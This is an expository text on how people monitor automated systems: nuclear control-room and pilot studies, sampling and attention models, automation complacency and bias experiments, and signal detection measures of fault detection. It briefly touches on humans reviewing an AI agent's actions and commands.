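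The analyst draws these shortcuts and asks when each one is safe. A pilot who sees 137 knots and thinks "the automatic throttle will correct that" has skipped working out what state the aircraft is in. Pilots come to rely on this shortcut because it works on nearly every approach, but it fails on this one. A step list would miss the skipped reasoning because it would show only that the pilot checked the airspeed.

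### Two nuclear control rooms

Vicente also studied monitoring in working control rooms with three other researchers. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* (Mumaw, Roth and colleagues, 2000) reports their study of operators at two plants during normal operation, when a control room is supposed to be quiet. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, a talk about the project, Roth explains that people commonly assume monitoring at such times resembles a vigilance task, in which someone waits for a rare signal.

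Both plants were in Canada. One had an older control room with almost entirely analogue, hard-wired instruments, and the other had a newer room with slightly more computer technology. The researchers watched the operators, interviewed them, and looked for undocumented techniques as well as established practice. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), an earlier conference paper, describes the same kind of fieldwork, covering 27 operators and more than 200 hours, and reports the same main findings.

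So much changed in the control rooms that the hard part of monitoring was deciding which changes were relevant and following them up, rather than spotting a subtle abnormality against a steady background. Suppose a shift begins with 30 unusual readings, and maintenance explains 29 of them. An operator who notices all 30 still has most of the work to do, which is to identify the one that maintenance doesn't explain and investigate it.

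Operators at both plants had found ways to make monitoring easier. They made important information stand out, removed or reduced meaningless changes, created information the designers had not intended, and used the equipment to do some of their remembering and comparing. For example, an operator filling a tank might set an alarm to sound at the level where filling should stop, so nobody has to keep checking it. Roth calls this "finishing the design". The researchers concluded that monitoring in normal operation is closer to solving problems than to waiting for signals, and that one model can cover both normal operation and emergencies.

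A written procedure for checking the panels would have contained few of these techniques, and operators could easily lose them when equipment is replaced. The study is good evidence that operators adapt their control rooms, but weaker evidence that the adaptations help them catch faults. Showing that would require comparing fault detection with and without the adaptations. Some adaptations could do harm. An operator who silences a nuisance alarm is distracted less, but will also miss any real warning from it.

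The agreement between the two plants also reveals little about computerised plants, because both control rooms were older ones (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001, *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain*). The team therefore went on to a modern plant with more automation and computer displays. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports about 88 hours with 11 operators there. These operators regulated their workload to keep it manageable, and they seemed to need more knowledge of the interface than operators of the older rooms. An analyst who listed only what operators must know about the reactor would miss these parts of the job.

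### How pilots' monitoring fails

Twenty years after the nuclear study, its lead author applied similar ideas to airline pilots. In *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) examine how pilots monitor an aircraft's path and energy. Airlines call one pilot the pilot flying and the other the pilot monitoring, though both have to monitor.

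The NASA authors collected examples of failure and sorted them by outcome into seven categories:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent upset | Pilots do not realise that the speed, nose angle or bank is becoming dangerous | Ethiopian 409 (2010) slowed and pitched up, and the crew seemed unaware of it for 27 seconds. 90 people died |
| Missed target | Pilots do not confirm that the aircraft is meeting, or will meet, an assigned height, speed or heading | A controller keeps an aircraft high for too long, and it cannot get down to the next height limit |
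| Wrong configuration | Pilots do not see that the aircraft is in the wrong state for what comes next | The crew of Spanair 5022 used the checklist but did not notice that the flaps were wrong for take-off |
| Missed change outside | Pilots do not pick up changes in weather, traffic or runways | Radio calls show that controllers are slowing other arrivals, and the crew does not prepare |
| Crew attention lost | Nobody is watching the flight path | Three crew members of Eastern 401 (1972) worked on a suspected landing-gear fault while the aircraft descended into the ground |
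| No call-out | The pilot monitoring does not tell the pilot flying about a deviation | On Asiana 214 the call came too late |
| No intervention | The pilot monitoring does not act when the pilot flying fails to correct a deviation | In some accidents the pilot monitoring knew that the problem was getting worse and did not stop it |

The categories help sort incident reports, but they don't identify causes. A pilot who makes no call-out may have missed the deviation, or may have seen it and kept quiet. An airline would need better displays or training in the first case and a change in how its crews talk to each other in the second.

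The NASA paper attributes monitoring failures to eight barriers to attention: high workload, interruptions and distractions, vigilance failures, mind-wandering, stress and fatigue, channelised attention, inattentional blindness, and automation. In channelised attention, a pilot focuses on one thing and misses even obvious cues. In some accidents, pilots kept pushing the nose down for ten seconds or more while an alarm called out "terrain". In inattentional blindness, a pilot looks straight at something unexpected and does not see it, which may be what happened with the flaps in the Spanair accident.

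Barriers can combine, as they did in the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which killed nine people and was much like the throttle failure in the landing example. A height sensor failed during the approach, and the aircraft behaved in ways the crew did not expect. The pilots had started the landing checklist when they saw one indication that the speed brake was armed and another that they should not arm it. The voice recorder captured them trying to resolve this while the airspeed fell below its target. An industry team studied 18 such events and found that something had drawn the crew's attention away from the flight path in every one. Mumaw, Billman and Feary conclude that urging pilots to stay vigilant will not work.

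### The sensemaking cycle

Their alternative begins with the situation model, the pilot's mental picture of what the aircraft is doing and will do next. Pilots build it from what they are seeing and hearing now, their experience, and their mental models, which are their general knowledge of how things such as an autopilot or a weather front work.

Monitoring then runs in a cycle. The pilot finds a gap or puzzle in the situation model, then uses the model to work out which displays are relevant and what they should show. The pilot checks those displays against what was expected, updates the model and identifies any action to take. The action creates new expectations, and the cycle starts again. Some information, such as an alarm, arrives without anyone looking for it.

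NASA researchers interviewed ten highly experienced airline pilots about situations that are hard to monitor. In one, an aircraft is cruising at 31,000 feet towards San Francisco and has to cross a point called LOZIT at or below 16,000 feet. The flight computer has planned the descent, but the controller tells the crew to stay high until further notice. A skilled pilot asks how long the aircraft can wait and still get down in time. Pilots commonly allow three nautical miles for each 1,000 feet, so losing 15,000 feet takes 45 miles, and the pilot treats a point 45 miles before LOZIT as a decision gate. The pilot listens to the radio to judge how long the delay will last, watches the wind, slows down to keep options open, and tracks the aircraft's position against the gate.

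During the wait, the altimeter reads 31,000 feet, as the controller ordered. Someone comparing each display with its assigned value would find nothing wrong until it was too late to descend. The gate exists only in the pilot's head, so a table of displays and tolerances would include it only if an analyst had asked how pilots think about the problem.

### Making sense, or scanning?

Mumaw, Billman and Feary draw a strong conclusion, that monitoring is sensemaking and not scanning. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

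1. A reading means little until the pilot compares it with an expected value.
2. Expected values come from the situation model, because most displays show separate quantities and leave the pilot to relate them.
3. The situation determines which displays are relevant, so skilled pilots do not look continuously at all of them.
4. If skill were a matter of scanning, eye-tracking research should have found a pattern that skilled pilots share and less skilled pilots lack. After more than 60 years it has not.
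5. Analysts and trainers should therefore concentrate on what pilots understand.

The first three premises are convincing, and the LOZIT case illustrates all of them, but the interviews don't test them. The researchers already had their model and were looking for links between pilots' thinking and their use of displays, so it isn't surprising that they found some.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. In *Monitoring for Flight Path Management*, a set of slides for an airline pilots' union, Feary, Mumaw and Billman (2020) summarise research on the order in which pilots look at the main instruments during a manual approach. In one study of 51 pilots, 60% used a radial pattern, centred on the display of the aircraft's attitude, and 30% used a circular one. Skilled pilots did not differ much from others in the patterns they used. According to the NASA report, no one has found a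 meaningful pattern across the whole flight deck.

Studies of how long pilots look at each display give conflicting results. Lefrancois and colleagues (2016) had 20 Airbus pilots fly a manual approach, and the four best spent more of their time looking at attitude and the two landing beams than the other 16. Reynal and colleagues (2017) put ten Boeing pilots on an automatic approach that they should have broken off. The five who wrongly continued spent more time looking at attitude than the five who climbed away. Dehais and colleagues (2017) compared the six best of 12 crews with the other six in an unexpected climb-away. The largest difference was in the pilot monitoring, who looked at airspeed 19% of the time in the best crews and under 12% in the others.

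These findings count against the idea of one correct scan, but they don't show that looking is unimportant, and the airspeed result suggests that it matters. The groups were tiny, and individual pilots within a single study sometimes differed by a factor of two or more. The conflict over attitude may have a simple explanation, because a pilot flying by hand needs the attitude display to steer and a pilot supervising the autopilot doesn't. Percentages of time also don't show whether a pilot looked at the right moment, as the NASA authors acknowledge. It would be safer to conclude that monitoring requires more than scanning, but still requires it, because even a pilot with an excellent situation model has to look at the airspeed to find out that it is wrong.

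The February slides and the December report, by the same three people, differ on whether to list vigilance as a barrier. The slides leave it out and have the heading "Monitoring is Not . . . Vigilance", on the grounds that pilots don't typically sustain attention on a single source. The report includes it, citing Warm and colleagues (2008) for the finding that performance can fall after as little as 15 minutes of sustained attention, even when nothing interrupts the person.

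The two documents are compatible if the slide describes what monitoring skill consists of and the report describes what can stop a pilot from using it. But the sensemaking account is then less complete than its slogan suggests. The cycle starts when the pilot notices a gap, and a pilot whose attention has lapsed may not notice one, however much they know. If the slide is right about how pilots attend, the report also needs a reason for applying laboratory results about uninterrupted watching to a flight deck, and whether such results hold at work is disputed. An assessor can't settle this by interview, because experts can explain how they made sense of a situation but can hardly say how often they failed to start.

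### How far to trust the results

Whether ten pilots or 27 operators are enough to support conclusions about a profession depends on how common the knowledge is. If half of all experts would mention a cue, the chance that ten independent interviews all miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If only one expert in ten would mention it, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and even 27 interviews would miss it 6% of the time (0.9²⁷). A small sample will probably reveal what most experts know but may miss what only a few have discovered, which is a problem when the faults are rare.

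More interviews don't help with cues that nobody can report. Woods and Hollnagel describe a team that watched nuclear operators handle simulated faults in the year after the Three Mile Island accident. The observers noticed that one of the operators would go over to check the reactor displays, but they couldn't tell how he knew to do so. When they asked what had prompted the checks, the operators gave only vague answers. Annett's operators, who relied on the sound of machinery without knowing it, had the same trouble identifying their cue.

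The remedy is to watch people as well as question them. In *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993), Woods explains how to run process tracing as a field experiment. The researcher gives practitioners a realistic problem and follows, step by step, what they do and say as they work on it. If the researcher stages a fault, they know about it whether or not the person monitoring notices, which also avoids the bias towards remembered successes.

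Analysts may also disagree, and a simple percentage can make their agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose two analysts divide an interview into 40 passages and each marks ten as decision points, six of them the same. They agree on 32 passages (the six both marked and the 26 neither did), or 80%. But two people marking ten passages each at random would agree on 62.5% on average (0.25² + 0.75²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or 0.47, which is only moderate. Abstraction hierarchies are even harder to compare, because two analysts can use different words for the same function or divide it in different places. An organisation should at least have a second analyst work from the same material before it redesigns anything.

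The Canadian fieldwork took more than seven hours per operator and the follow-up took eight, not counting analysis of the notes. Few organisations can spend that long on every row of a task table, so it makes sense to draw up the table first and save the interviews for steps where a miss would have serious consequences and judgement can make a difference. An airline with the budget for ten interviews about the automatic landing would learn more by asking about airspeed and thrust than about the last 50 feet, where even the best pilot has only four seconds.

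## How often a monitor should look, and when looking less is complacency

In the landing table, the pilot looks at the airspeed every five seconds, but the table gives no basis for that interval. An assessor needs a way to calculate it, both to plan the job and to judge the person doing it. Calling a monitor complacent means claiming that they looked less often than they should have, and that claim means little until someone has worked out how often they should look.

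### Senders's sampling model

In 1964 the psychologist John Senders proposed a standard for how often a monitor should look at each gauge. He treated the gauge's reading as a signal with a bandwidth *W*, the frequency of its fastest movement in cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). He applied a theorem from communications engineering that 2*W* evenly spaced samples a second are enough to reconstruct a signal with no frequency above *W*. A gauge with a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz takes at least 20 seconds to swing up and back, so a monitor can follow it with two looks per swing, or one every ten seconds.

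Suppose a monitor has three gauges and each look takes half a second:

| Bandwidth (*W*) | Looks per second (2*W*) | Time between looks | Share of the monitor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 Hz | 0.1 | 10 s | 5% |
| 0.1 Hz | 0.2 | 5 s | 10% |
| 0.2 Hz | 0.4 | 2.5 s | 20% |
| All three | 0.7 | | 35% |

This leaves 65% of the monitor's time for other work. Each extra 0.2 Hz gauge would take another 20%, so the monitor could handle three more but not four.

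The five-second interval between looks in the landing table corresponds to a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz. If flight data showed that airspeed changed only half as fast, a look every ten seconds would be enough. That would ease the load on the pilot, who spent four of every five seconds on the four main readings.

Senders found that people looked more often at faster gauges and that the rate rose roughly linearly with bandwidth. But they looked at slow gauges more often than the theorem requires and at fast ones less often. The extra looks at slow gauges may be sensible, since the theorem assumes a perfect memory and people forget what a gauge showed.

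Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter repeated the experiment in 2018 with 86 people and modern eye-tracking equipment, and their results closely resembled the original ones. They also found that people looked at a dial depending on its pointer's position and speed, rather than on a fixed timetable. This can be more efficient than looking at regular intervals, because a pointer in the middle of its range can be left longer than one heading for the limit. In theory, a monitor who takes in a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only *W* looks a second, half of Senders's figure.

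A more serious limitation is that bandwidth describes how a reading normally moves. A good autopilot keeps airspeed almost constant, so *W* is close to zero and, by the formula, the pilot hardly ever needs to look. But if the throttle fails, the stall warning comes about 20 seconds later. An analyst therefore has to use the shorter of two intervals, the one needed to follow the reading and the one needed to catch a fault in time. The formula also treats all gauges as equally important, although missing a change in airspeed close to the ground is far more dangerous than missing a change in cabin temperature.

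### Four influences on where people look

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a broader model called SEEV, after salience, effort, expectancy and value. It gives the probability that someone will attend to an area of the display:

*P*(*A*) = *s*·*S* − *ef*·*EF* + *ex*·*EX* + *v*·*V*

*S* is how much the area stands out, and *EF* is the effort of looking there, such as turning the head. *EX* is how often the person expects something to change, which is another form of Senders's bandwidth. *V* is how much the information matters to the task. The lower-case letters are weights. Analysts usually rank the areas on each factor and convert the totals into shares of attention.

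The next table does this for three displays in the automatic landing. The ranks are invented, and every weight is 1.

| Display | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score on all four | Share | Share from expectancy and value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 42% | 38% |
| Autopilot mode | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 33% | 31% |
| Engine thrust | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 25% | 31% |

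Wickens says expectancy and value should guide a skilled operator's attention, while salience and effort can pull it elsewhere. The last column is therefore the standard against which to compare the prediction in the column before it. The prediction for the thrust display is six percentage points below the standard because the display is harder to look at, so a designer should move it closer to the airspeed display.

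SEEV predicts where people look on average well. Horrey, Wickens and Consalus tested it in 2006 on people driving in a simulator while using a device in the car, and it accounted for about 95% of the variance in where they looked. That figure describes how average looking differed between a few areas and conditions, so it doesn't show that the model can predict a particular driver's next glance. The drivers didn't look at the road more when lane keeping became more demanding, apparently because they could stay in their lane using peripheral vision.

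The basic model covers only looking, so it does not show whether the person registered what was there, although a later version, N-SEEV, also predicts whether people notice an event. This gap matters for complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes two research teams' attempts to prevent missed failures by moving the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, where looking at them takes almost no effort. Neither attempt worked, which suggests that people can keep their eyes near a gauge while attending to something else.

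### The complacency experiments

With a standard in place, an assessor can measure complacency. If a gauge needs checking every five seconds and the monitor checks it every 20, they are making a quarter of the necessary checks. Merritt and colleagues report that definitions of complacency generally require that a human is monitoring, that they check less than the standard requires, and that a failure results. But a monitor who hardly ever checks is complacent even when nothing goes wrong, and Merritt and colleagues note the objection that requiring a failure defines complacency partly by its supposed effect.

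The best-known experiments measured only the failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the first of two experiments, participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine handled four gauges.

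*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in an experiment with 24 participants. A pointer moved away from its normal position 16 times every ten minutes. Usually a red light came on and the automation corrected the malfunction within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that the pointer had moved and press a key before it reset itself.

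For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. Half of them had automation that caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, and the other half had automation that caught nine. For the remaining participants, reliability alternated between these two levels from block to block. Parasuraman and colleagues expected constant reliability to encourage a fixed belief that the automation could be left alone.

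The two groups began at about the same level, but a clear gap had opened after about 20 minutes. Overall, participants with variable automation caught about 82% of the failures, and those with constant automation caught about 33%. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant-automation group then improved but did not catch up with the variable-automation group.

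In the second experiment, where the gauges were their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable. They could therefore see the failures, but had trouble when other work competed for their attention. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, describes a related study in which people caught 70% of engine malfunctions when watching for them unaided and under 40% when automation was doing the watching. Experience offers only partial protection, since pilots with the automation still caught under 60%.

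However, automation does not always make detection worse. Gawron also describes an experiment by Ephrath and Curry (1977), in which 15 professional pilots made simulated landings with one, both or neither of the aircraft's axes under automatic control. They missed failures only on an axis they were flying by hand. Rouse suggested, plausibly in Gawron's view, that manual control helps detection when it provides cues to the failure and leaves the person enough attention to use them.

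Critics of the 1993 experiments also complained that the automation failed far too often. Even the more reliable version failed 12 times an hour, whereas *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* refers to operators whose systems fail once in ten million hours. Molloy and Parasuraman responded in 1996 with an experiment in which the automation failed once in a 30-minute session, either early or late. Only about half of the people who had other tasks noticed an early failure, and fewer noticed a late one.

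This partly answers the complaint. Rare failures did not make people more alert, and people missed failures even when the automation did not break down constantly. But one failure in half an hour is still frequent by industrial standards. Each person also faced only one failure, which they either caught or missed, and a miss could mean that they rarely looked or that they happened to look away at the wrong moment.

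### From a miss to a verdict

An accident investigator who concludes from a missed fault that the monitor was complacent is relying on an argument with several steps:

1. Evidence of the fault was on display.
2. The monitor did not report it.
3. The monitor did not report it because they did not look in time.
4. A monitor who looked as often as the task warranted would have looked in time.
5. Therefore the monitor looked less often than the task warranted.

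The first two premises are usually easy to establish from recordings. The third can fail when the evidence is faint. Gawron cites a 1968 simulator study in which pilots missed 39 of 216 autopilot failures when the autopilot stopped controlling, but only 5 of 216 when it made the aircraft drift. They also missed fewer failures when they had a caution light. It is hard to blame complacency for differences that depend on the type of failure and the warning.

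Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki disputed the fourth premise in 2000. A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. Under Senders's model, for example, a monitor should check the 0.05 Hz gauge every ten seconds. If a fault shows on it for only two seconds, a monitor who follows the model exactly will miss it 80% of the time. A miss therefore doesn't prove complacency, and even a series of misses doesn't prove it unless someone has compared the person's pattern of looking with the best possible strategy.

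Moray called monitoring at the best rate "eutactic". Looking less often than that is complacency, and looking more often is scepticism, which is also a problem because it takes time from other work. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article for accident investigators, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator".

The instructions in the 1993 experiments partly support this objection. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, participants were told that the gauges would be automated and that they should therefore focus on tracking and fuel. They were also told that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. A participant who concentrated on tracking was therefore following part of the instructions.

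It is hard to say how often participants should have looked, because the answer depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with an interruption to the other tasks. For a rough calculation, assume that one glance covers all four gauges and always reveals a failure. With the more reliable automation, two failures were each visible for ten seconds out of 600, so one glance in 30 would find one. With the less reliable automation, seven failures were visible for a total of 70 seconds, so about one glance in nine would find one. A glance is therefore worthwhile only if missing a failure does more than 30 times as much harm as the interruption in the first case, or about nine times as much in the second.

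If a miss is more than 30 times as bad as a glance, both groups should look every ten seconds, which is just often enough to catch everything. If it is less than nine times as bad, neither group should look at all. The automation's reliability affects the right strategy only when the ratio is between nine and 30. The participants were given no such ratio, so nobody can tell from their misses alone whether they were looking too little.

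Bagheri and Jamieson worked out the best strategy more formally in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). In their model, too, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others but improved over time. They considered this inconsistent with complacency. The improvement suggests that people were still learning the task, but checking can improve and still fall short of what the task needs.

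Moray and Inagaki's objection does not fully explain another comparison in the 1993 results. Participants with variable automation faced an average of 4.5 failures per block. Those with constantly poor automation had the same instructions and competing tasks but faced seven failures, so each glance was more likely to catch one. If frequent looking was worthwhile for the variable group, it was even more worthwhile for them. Yet they did no better than participants whose automation was constantly good, and far worse than the variable group.

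At least one group was therefore probably not using the best strategy, but the experiment cannot show which, because the variable group may have been too sceptical. The groups were also small, and the results don't identify any one participant as complacent. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that eye-tracking studies have since confirmed that people look at raw data less when automation is working than when they do the task by hand. Automation is supposed to let people look less, so looking less is complacency only when they look less than the standard requires.

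### Recording what people checked

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey avoided the problem in a 2008 study in which 24 people ran a simulated process control system with an automated aid. When something went wrong with the process, the aid gave a diagnosis and recommended a remedy. The operator could accept the diagnosis at once or check it first against the system's readings.

For each diagnosis, the researchers knew which readings a person would need to see to verify it. They recorded which of these each participant called up, and used the difference as the measure of complacency. If a diagnosis of a leaking valve needs four readings to confirm it and an operator checks two, the operator has done half of the necessary checking, even if the diagnosis turns out to be correct.

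The measure replaces the doubtful third and fourth premises with observations. An assessor no longer has to use a miss to guess how often someone looked, and can measure complacency on every diagnosis without waiting for the aid to fail. When people review a coding agent's edits, software could similarly record which changed files they opened before approving.

Participants checked too little by this standard. Half of them had seen wrong diagnoses during training, while the others had only been told that the aid could make mistakes. Those who had seen the errors checked more, though still not everything they needed to. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis in the experiment, some participants followed it, and they tended to be the ones who had been checking least. Most of the people who checked too little did not follow the wrong diagnosis, so they would have passed a test that counted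 only wrong decisions.

Moray and Inagaki could still object that complete verification isn't always the best strategy. If an aid is wrong once in 10,000 diagnoses, checking takes ten minutes and a mistake is easy to reverse, an operator may be right to skip some checks. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's standard specifies what a person needs to know to be sure, but an organisation has to decide when being sure is worth the time. The method also suits a diagnosis made at a definite moment better than a gauge that someone has to watch all day. For the gauge, an assessor would have to combine a record of when the person looked with a model like Senders's and a measure of how serious each miss is.

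### Complacency, automation bias and trust

People often use "complacency", "automation bias" and "trust" interchangeably, but the three call for different measurements. Complacency is too little checking. Automation bias is a tendency to rely on the machine's output instead of one's own judgement. It leads to omission errors, in which a person does nothing because the machine has raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows bad advice. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will perform its task.

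Suppose a flight computer recommends the wrong landing speed. A pilot who doesn't check the figure against the aircraft's weight is complacent, provided the check was worth making. A pilot who checks the weight, sees that the figure looks odd and uses it anyway because it came from the computer shows automation bias but not complacency. Asking pilots whether they trust the computer may not separate these cases, because both might say yes, as might a pilot who makes every check because the airline requires it.

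Complacency can also occur when trust is low. Merritt and colleagues point out that a heavy workload can draw attention away from monitoring even when the person doubts the machine. An airline that lectured an overloaded pilot about overtrust would be treating the wrong problem, because the pilot needs a lighter workload.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. Someone who checks too little is more likely to follow bad advice. But in later experiments, Manzey's group found that some people followed a wrong diagnosis even after calling up every reading that contradicted it. These people would get a perfect score if judged only on their checks, so an assessor also has to see what they decide when the advice is wrong.

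The review finds complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. In the 2008 experiment, experience of wrong diagnoses did lead people to check more, which fits the review's conclusion only if "prevent" means "eliminate". An organisation can reasonably use such training, as long as it doesn't count on operators to check everything.

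### What questionnaires can predict

It would help to identify complacent people before giving them a monitoring job. The usual tool for this is the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which dates from 1993. It asks people how far they agree with statements about automation, such as that they would feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

Merritt and colleagues object that such statements are mainly about trust in particular machines, some of them obsolete, like video recorders. They wrote ten new items and tested them on 475 people online. The items fell into two groups, one about using automation to reduce workload and the other about the need to monitor it. The researchers then described situations with automation and a heavy workload, and asked respondents how often they would check the system. Only the monitoring items predicted the answers, with a correlation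 of magnitude 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variance.

The outcome was what people said they would do, in the same survey that had just asked for their opinions about monitoring. Some of the agreement between the two may reflect a wish to be consistent. Nobody in the study had to monitor anything, and Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that measures of actual monitoring, such as eye tracking, would be stronger evidence.

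Merritt and colleagues cite several studies in which scores on the older scale correlated with how well people did a task or detected errors, but it is less clear what those correlations mean. When 40 undergraduates worked with a partly automated simulation, those with high complacency scores were worse both at monitoring the automation and at the tracking task they did by hand. Complacency about automation would not explain poor manual tracking, so the scale may partly measure boredom or general inattention.

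Scores like these can help researchers compare groups, but they are a poor basis for decisions about individuals. Suppose the newer monitoring items predicted real checking as well as they predicted the survey answers, and an employer rejected the half of its applicants with the worse scores. If both measures were normally distributed, about 36% of those rejected would be among the better half at checking. The employer would learn more by giving each applicant a few diagnoses to verify and recording which readings they looked at.

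## Measuring detection: telling faults apart and deciding to report them

A record of which readings someone checked doesn't show whether they recognised a fault or would have reported it, so an assessor also has to count hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the limits of the senses, turns these counts into two numbers. Sensitivity is how well someone tells faults from normal operation, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before reporting a fault.

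### Two curves and a cut-off

Suppose Ana reviews the actions of an automated system, and each action strikes her as more or less suspicious. Faults look more suspicious on average than correct actions, but some faults look ordinary and a few correct actions look odd. A graph of how often each degree of suspicion occurs has two overlapping bell curves, one for correct actions and one for faults. Ana chooses a cut-off on the scale of suspicion and reports every action beyond it. Because the curves overlap, she can't catch every fault without also reporting some correct actions.

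Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive *c* means that the monitor is reluctant to report, and a negative *c* means that they report readily. An assessor calculates both from the hit rate (the share of faults reported) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound actions reported):

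d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of its peak, so *z*(0.5) is 0, and 80% lies to the left of a point 0.842 standard deviations to the right of the peak, so *z*(0.8) is 0.842.

Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are faults. Ana catches 40 of the faults and reports 5% of the 9,950 sound actions. Her hit rate is 0.8 and her false-alarm rate is 0.05, and the corresponding *z* values are 0.842 and −1.645. Her d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49, and her *c* is −½(0.842 − 1.645), or about 0.40. She tells faults from sound actions well and is slightly reluctant to report.

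Most of her reports are still wrong. Five per cent of 9,950 is about 498 false alarms, so only 40 of her 538 reports, or about 7%, concern real faults. A manager who saw only the reports might conclude that Ana can't do the job, but the figure is low mainly because faults are so rare.

### Comparing two monitors

Ben reviews the same actions and catches 45 of the 50 faults, five more than Ana, but he also reports 20% of the sound actions. His d′ is about 2.12, lower than hers, and his *c* is −0.22. He catches more faults because he reports more readily. If Ana lowered her cut-off until she also caught 90% of the faults, she would report about 11% of the sound actions, compared with Ben's 20%.

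In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make the same objection to research that scores people only on how many targets they detect. A hit rate can fall because sensitivity drops or because the criterion for reporting rises. Clearer displays might help someone who can't tell faults apart, but someone who can tell them apart and doesn't report them may need different instructions.

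Hit rates can mislead when false alarm rates differ. In an experiment reported in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), people looked for a target letter among similar shapes, which either stayed still or drifted across the screen. They found 52% of the targets in the still displays and 40% in the moving ones, but raised false alarms 19% of the time in the still displays and under 2% in the moving ones. These averages give a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.9 for the still displays and 1.9 for the moving ones, so by this measure people detected targets better in the moving displays, even though they found fewer of them.

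Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is also hard to interpret from the hit rate of 13.6% alone. The testers' d′ would be about 1.2 if they refused 1% of harmless commands, but only about 0.2 if they refused 10%, which would mean they could hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

Even d′ is imprecise when it is estimated from too few faults. The difference of about 0.36 between Ana's d′ and Ben's has a standard error of about 0.3, because each hit rate is based on only 50 faults. An employer shouldn't promote Ana over Ben on that evidence.

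### Where the cut-off should be

The best cut-off depends on how common faults are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Ana should report an action if the expected cost of staying silent is higher than the expected cost of reporting it. If *p* is the base rate, this is true when the evidence is more likely to come from a fault than from a sound action by a factor of at least

β = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)

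For two bell curves of equal width, that point lies at *c* = ln(β)/d′. The cost of each mistake is measured relative to the correct response, so the cost of a miss excludes damage that would have happened even if someone had reported the fault.

The next table gives the best cut-off for someone with Ana's sensitivity and base rate, assuming they can place it exactly where they want.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best *c* | Faults caught, of 50 | False alarms | Share of reports that are real faults |
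|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 9 | 4 | 70% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 31 | 150 | 17% |
| 73 | 0.40 | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| 1,000 | −0.65 | 49 | 2,750 | 2% |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, Ana should let 41 of the 50 faults through, because if she caught more, the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra faults caught. Her cut-off of 0.40 is right if a miss is about 73 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, she should report more than a quarter of the sound actions, which may be more than her colleagues will tolerate.

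An organisation that tells monitors to "catch everything without raising false alarms" leaves them to guess how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Two equally able monitors may then score very differently because they guessed differently. The organisation should make a rough comparison itself, tell the monitors, and judge their criterion against it.

### Why people miss rare targets

According to the formula, monitors should become more reluctant to report as faults become rarer. People who search images do miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists, airport screeners and drivers also show the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence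 effect with probe trials*.

If a shift in the criterion caused the whole increase in misses, *c* must have risen by about 0.95. An ideal observer whose relative weighting of misses and false alarms stayed the same would have raised it by ln(99)/d′, which is more than 0.95 for any d′ below 4.8. By that standard, the people in the experiment became too reluctant to report targets only if misses mattered much more than false alarms, as they do with tumours and weapons.

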